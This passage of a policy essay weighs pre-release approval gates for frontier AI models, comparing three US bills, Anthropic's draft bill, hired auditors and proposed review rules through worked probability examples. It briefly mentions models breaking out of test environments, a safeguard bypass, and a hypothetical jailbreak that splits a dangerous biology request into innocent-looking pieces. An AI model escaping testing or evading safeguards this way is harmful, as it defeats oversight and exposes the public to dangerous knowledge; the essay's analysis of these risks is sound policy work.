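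The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, makes a different argument in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), that the power to keep products off the market makes companies produce evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. The earlier calculations support this, because developers with too little at stake didn't test voluntarily, and a veto would stop them from selling an untested model.

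*Certified Safe* is mainly about when to check models, and AI Now's argument is about why firms would produce evidence at all. The two ideas are compatible, but both depend on what evidence the regulator accepts, because developers will produce whatever is enough for approval, even if that is only a high score on a multiple-choice test.

### What a gate would cost

A gate delays every product, including the useful ones. The FDA aims to review a standard drug in ten months, which would be far too long for AI. A ten-month review that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have ended in February 2027, three months after the company published the system card for Mythos 5.2.

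Even a short review must prevent large harms to be worthwhile. Suppose a 30-day review costs the public $500 million in lost benefits per model, and testers stop eight dangerous models in every 100 they review. Reviewing 100 models would cost $50 billion, so the eight dangerous ones would have to cause more than $6.25 billion of harm each, on average, to justify the reviews. With a 100-day wait at the same daily cost, that threshold would rise to about $21 billion. Either figure will seem plausible to people who expect AI to cause catastrophes, but not to those who expect ordinary software faults.

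Waiting is also harder for start-ups than for large companies, especially when nobody knows how long it will last. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three US proposals, reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter praising the bill for tying its coverage to substantial spending on AI research. The exemption becomes less safe as training gets cheaper, because a small developer may eventually be able to afford to train a dangerous model.

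Political misuse is the objection that deserves the most weight after June 2026. A gate gives officials power over every release, including those where no one has raised an alarm. They could delay an opponent's model, as some people suspected in Anthropic's case, or approve a friend's too easily, which would attract less attention. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and reviewers are normally as accurate as the sharp alarm described earlier. If they stop only 40% of a favoured company's dangerous models, the chance that one of its approved models is dangerous rises from 2.3% to 6.6%.

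Rejecting a formal gate wouldn't remove this danger, because officials restricted two companies' models in June without one. The practical question is whether a law would constrain officials more than an unpublished framework does.

### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law.

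| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes a delay | A government order to block a dangerous model | Every advanced model waits for approval | Testing before internal or external use, failure to meet safety standards, or an emergency order |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
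| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| Type of friction | Mainly a tripwire | A gate | A gate, with an emergency tripwire |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

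The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That threshold is ten times the EU's and has the same weakness, since better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the government could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The government could therefore have acted on a dangerous model before its release, provided that someone told it about the model.

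The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. A decision to block a model would therefore depend on officials' judgement of what is dangerous, and outsiders would have no published standard to check that decision against. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other signatories had asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and independent audits that no company can refuse.

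Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the three proposals, it is closest to the FDA's system because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. One important difference is that GPT-5.6 would plainly have needed permission under MONITOR, whereas in July a White House official could deny that it had needed anyone's.

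The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give developers more reason to test.

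SAFE's evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. This would only partly address harm before release, because a model can break out of a test environment, and Jacobs complains that some already have.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would slow safe and dangerous work alike, so outsiders could learn nothing about a particular model from it. It could still give testers time to catch up.

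The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. For comparison, Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's newest model 18 months before these proposals appeared. Until those other measures began, officials could stop a model but would have no regular testing to help them decide when to do so. They would depend on warnings from developers and rivals, as they did on Amazon's in June.

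The public descriptions give little detail about deadlines, published reasons or appeals. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives no review period for any of the three proposals. Jacobs's office promises "due process" without describing it. General law would fill some of the gaps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that denies an application must normally give the applicant a brief explanation, and the applicant can usually challenge the decision in court. A court can also order action if the agency has delayed unreasonably. But the explanation needn't be public, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

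### Anthropic's narrower tripwire

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

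Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

A block under such a rule would be very informative. Suppose officials could meet the standard for only 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocked one safe model in 1,000. If one model in ten was dangerous, a blocked model would have a 96% chance of being dangerous. But 80% of the dangerous models would go on sale, and an unblocked model would still have an 8% chance of being dangerous. Making delays informative is therefore a poor goal on its own, because regulators could achieve it most easily by delaying very few models.

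### Auditors that companies hire

Some outside auditing will start without a new law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

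The companies are to hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The commitments are also voluntary, so an auditor's finding would delay a model only if the company chose to act on it or the government intervened.

An auditor that raises an alarm may lose the developer as a client, even though it doesn't lose sales when a model is late. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year and an alarm raises the chance that it switches auditors by 30 percentage points. The alarm then costs the auditor an expected $1.5 million for each year of business it might have kept. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would prohibit bonuses for favorable results, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

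Competition could make this worse. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers will compete to please them, and it may be years before a catastrophe exposes a lenient one. The market would work better if the regulator assigned verifiers to developers and paid them from a levy on the whole industry.

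The government could also test the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that an approval gate is only as binding as the agency's capacity allows.

Developers must have a reason not to hide test results, whoever does the testing. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act required developers to report hazards that auditors found, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If reporting a hazard would lead to a delay costing $100 million, a developer would save money by hiding it and paying the penalty. If auditors reported directly to the regulator, developers could not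 withhold the findings. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing rules put trade secrets at risk. That is a reason to limit who sees the results, but the regulator still has to see them.

### Five features of an informative delay

The evidence from drugs and from the AI cases of 2026 points to five features that would help outsiders learn from a delay.

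**Reviews should have a fixed default period, extended only for a named finding.** With a 30-day default, outsiders would learn something only from an extension, and only if they knew what could justify one, which they don't under the executive order of 2 June. Some of the FDA evidence suggests that deadlines can hurry reviewers, so testers who run out of time should also be able to ask for more. The regulator should label such an extension "testing unfinished" so that nobody mistakes it for a safety finding.

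None of the three proposals clearly commits the regulator to publishing its reasons for refusing a model. When the FDA kept its refusal letters private, companies left most of the agency's objections out of their press releases. An AI regulator could say which safeguard failed and how seriously, but withhold how it was defeated until the developer had fixed it.

SAFE does the most to ensure that testers lose nothing from a delay, because its evaluators would work for the government. FRONTIER and MONITOR could do as well if the regulator chose and paid the verification organisations. But independent testers may raise more false alarms, as noted earlier, so the regulator would have to check their accuracy.

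**A delay in proportion to the finding.** In June 2026, everyone lost access to Fable 5 after a bypass unlocked a narrow set of abilities. A weakness in a model's biology safeguards might justify blocking biology questions. Evidence that its weights could be stolen would justify stronger restrictions, because a thief could remove any block. SAFE comes closest to allowing such distinctions, since CAISI could limit growth or require a certain level of human oversight, but its emergency power is a power to halt.

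Regulators tend to neglect later checks of how often alarms were right. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

AI regulators have an advantage over the FDA in checking past decisions. Nobody can find out what a refused drug would have done to patients, but a developer can keep a secure copy of a model that testers flagged, and another team can attack it a year later with better methods. That team should also attack a random sample of the models that passed, to estimate how many dangerous ones the testers missed.

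These checks would take years to give a precise answer. If developers released 30 models a year and one in ten was dangerous, the sharp alarm described earlier would go off about 11 times in three years. If seven of those alarms were correct, the true share of correct alarms could still be from about 35% to 85%. A regulator could learn faster by planting weaknesses in test copies of models and counting how many the testers found.

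### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2028. The model is excellent at programming and good enough at biology to be worrying. Nobody has noticed yet that users can get past its safeguards and obtain dangerous biological advice by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces.

Suppose first that Congress has passed the MONITOR Act without adding a time limit or a duty to publish reasons. An independent organisation tests the model, the Commerce Department considers the results, and approval comes on 9 June, after 100 days. Customers can't tell whether the testers found the flaw and made the developer fix it, or missed it while the application waited behind someone else's.

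Suppose that 70% of reviews of dangerous models last at least 100 days, and that 50% of reviews of safe models also do because of backlogs and missing paperwork. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so a customer who initially thought the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous should have raised that estimate to only about 13% while waiting. Programmers, whose work had nothing to do with the flaw, waited the full 100 days.

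Under a rule with all five features and a default period of 30 days, testers paid by the regulator from an industry levy would find the same model's flaw on 21 March. Within days the regulator would announce that the model's biology safeguards had failed a standard test, but keep the technique secret. On 31 March the model would go on sale with a filter that blocks nearly all advanced biology, and the regulator would give the developer 30 more days to repair the safeguards. Programmers could start using the model, but biologists would have to wait or use something else.

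If the test is as accurate as the sharp alarm, the announcement should raise an outsider's estimate that the safeguards were dangerously weak from 10% to 64%. On 20 April the testers attack the repaired model and fail to get past its safeguards, and the regulator publicly lifts the restriction. In 2029 a different team attacks the saved March version and records whether the alarm was justified.

The second rule looks better in this comparison because the testers found the flaw in time, but they might have needed 80 days. In the model of regulatory learning described earlier, if 30 days of testing remove half of the uncertainty, 100 days remove 77% of it. An open-ended review would therefore catch some dangers that a 30-day one would miss. Testers who suspected a danger could cite "testing unfinished" as a reason to keep going, but they might not suspect anything by day 30. For the most dangerous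 capabilities, Congress might reasonably choose a longer default period, even though many safe models would have to wait too.
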